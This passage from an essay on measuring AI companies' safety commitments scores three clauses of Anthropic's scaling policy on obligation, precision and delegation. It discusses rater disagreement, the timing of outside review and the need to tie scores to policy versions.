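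| Clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | First rater's total | Second rater's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Outside review | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pausing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first rater's scores are now tied, whereas outside review used to score clearly higher, even though neither the weights nor the text has changed. So the choice of rungs can matter as much as the choice of weights, and it is easier to overlook because a published index usually lists its weights in one place.

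A single doubtful placement can matter as much. If a second coder placed the review clause one level higher on precision, the clause would rank first for both raters, whether they used the old ladders or the new ones. The coders who graded precision in Koremenos's treaties trained for months, and a reviewer still changed some of their grades by one level.

Five rungs are also too few for some promises in the same policy. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore drop the safeguard and still comply, provided it reports the change. This comply-or-explain rule is weaker than a duty to keep the safeguard and stronger than a duty to consider keeping it. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are weaker still, since the policy describes them as "not hard commitments but rather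 public goals". A single obligation score for the whole document would hide these differences.

The delegation rungs leave out timing. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust, and sends it to its outside reviewers within a week of doing so. The reviewers may therefore publish their objections after the company has decided to go ahead. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review happen before the board and the Trust consider the report. That would give reviewers a better chance of affecting the decision, but the clause would still score 0.50.

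### Reporting three scores

A rater can also publish the three scores separately instead of adding them. On the new ladders, the evaluation clause would score 0.75 for obligation, 0.75 for precision and 0 for delegation, and the review clause would score 0.50 on each. Readers could then see that, despite the first rater's tie, the evaluation clause is a fairly exact promise with no outside check, while the review clause is a looser promise that involves an outsider.

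The pausing clause ranks last for every rater who gives all three dimensions some weight, because it scores no higher than either of the other clauses on any dimension and lower on at least one. The order of the evaluation and outside review clauses depends on what the reader wants to know. The evaluation clause is more useful to a journalist waiting for the next risk report, while the review clause is more useful to someone who doubts that the report will be candid.

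Scoring sixty clauses on all three dimensions would produce 180 numbers, so an index of many companies may need to summarise them. It could count the clauses that reach a minimum score on every dimension, much as Mulesky and Sandholtz counted treaty obligations that were both strong and precise. None of these three clauses would meet a minimum of 0.75, and only the clause on outside review would meet a minimum of 0.50.

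Every score should name the version of the policy it rates. Zhu recommends this, along with scoring again after each revision, because otherwise researchers may be rating a promise the company has withdrawn. That could easily have happened with Anthropic's evaluation clause. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to carry out a new assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in a measure called effective compute. Version 3.0 dropped that trigger and introduced the regular risk reports. The announcement described the new schedule without saying that the old trigger had gone, so a rater who relied on the announcement could have kept giving credit for a trigger that no longer applied.

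A profile also shows which dimensions a redraft would improve. Suppose Anthropic promised to delay until a named outside panel agreed it had contained the risk. Obligation and delegation would go up, but precision would stay low because the panel would still have to decide what "contained" means. If Anthropic instead promised to delay until a model scored below 20 per cent on a published test, obligation and precision would go up and delegation would stay at zero. The second promise would be easier to check, but Anthropic would still choose the test.
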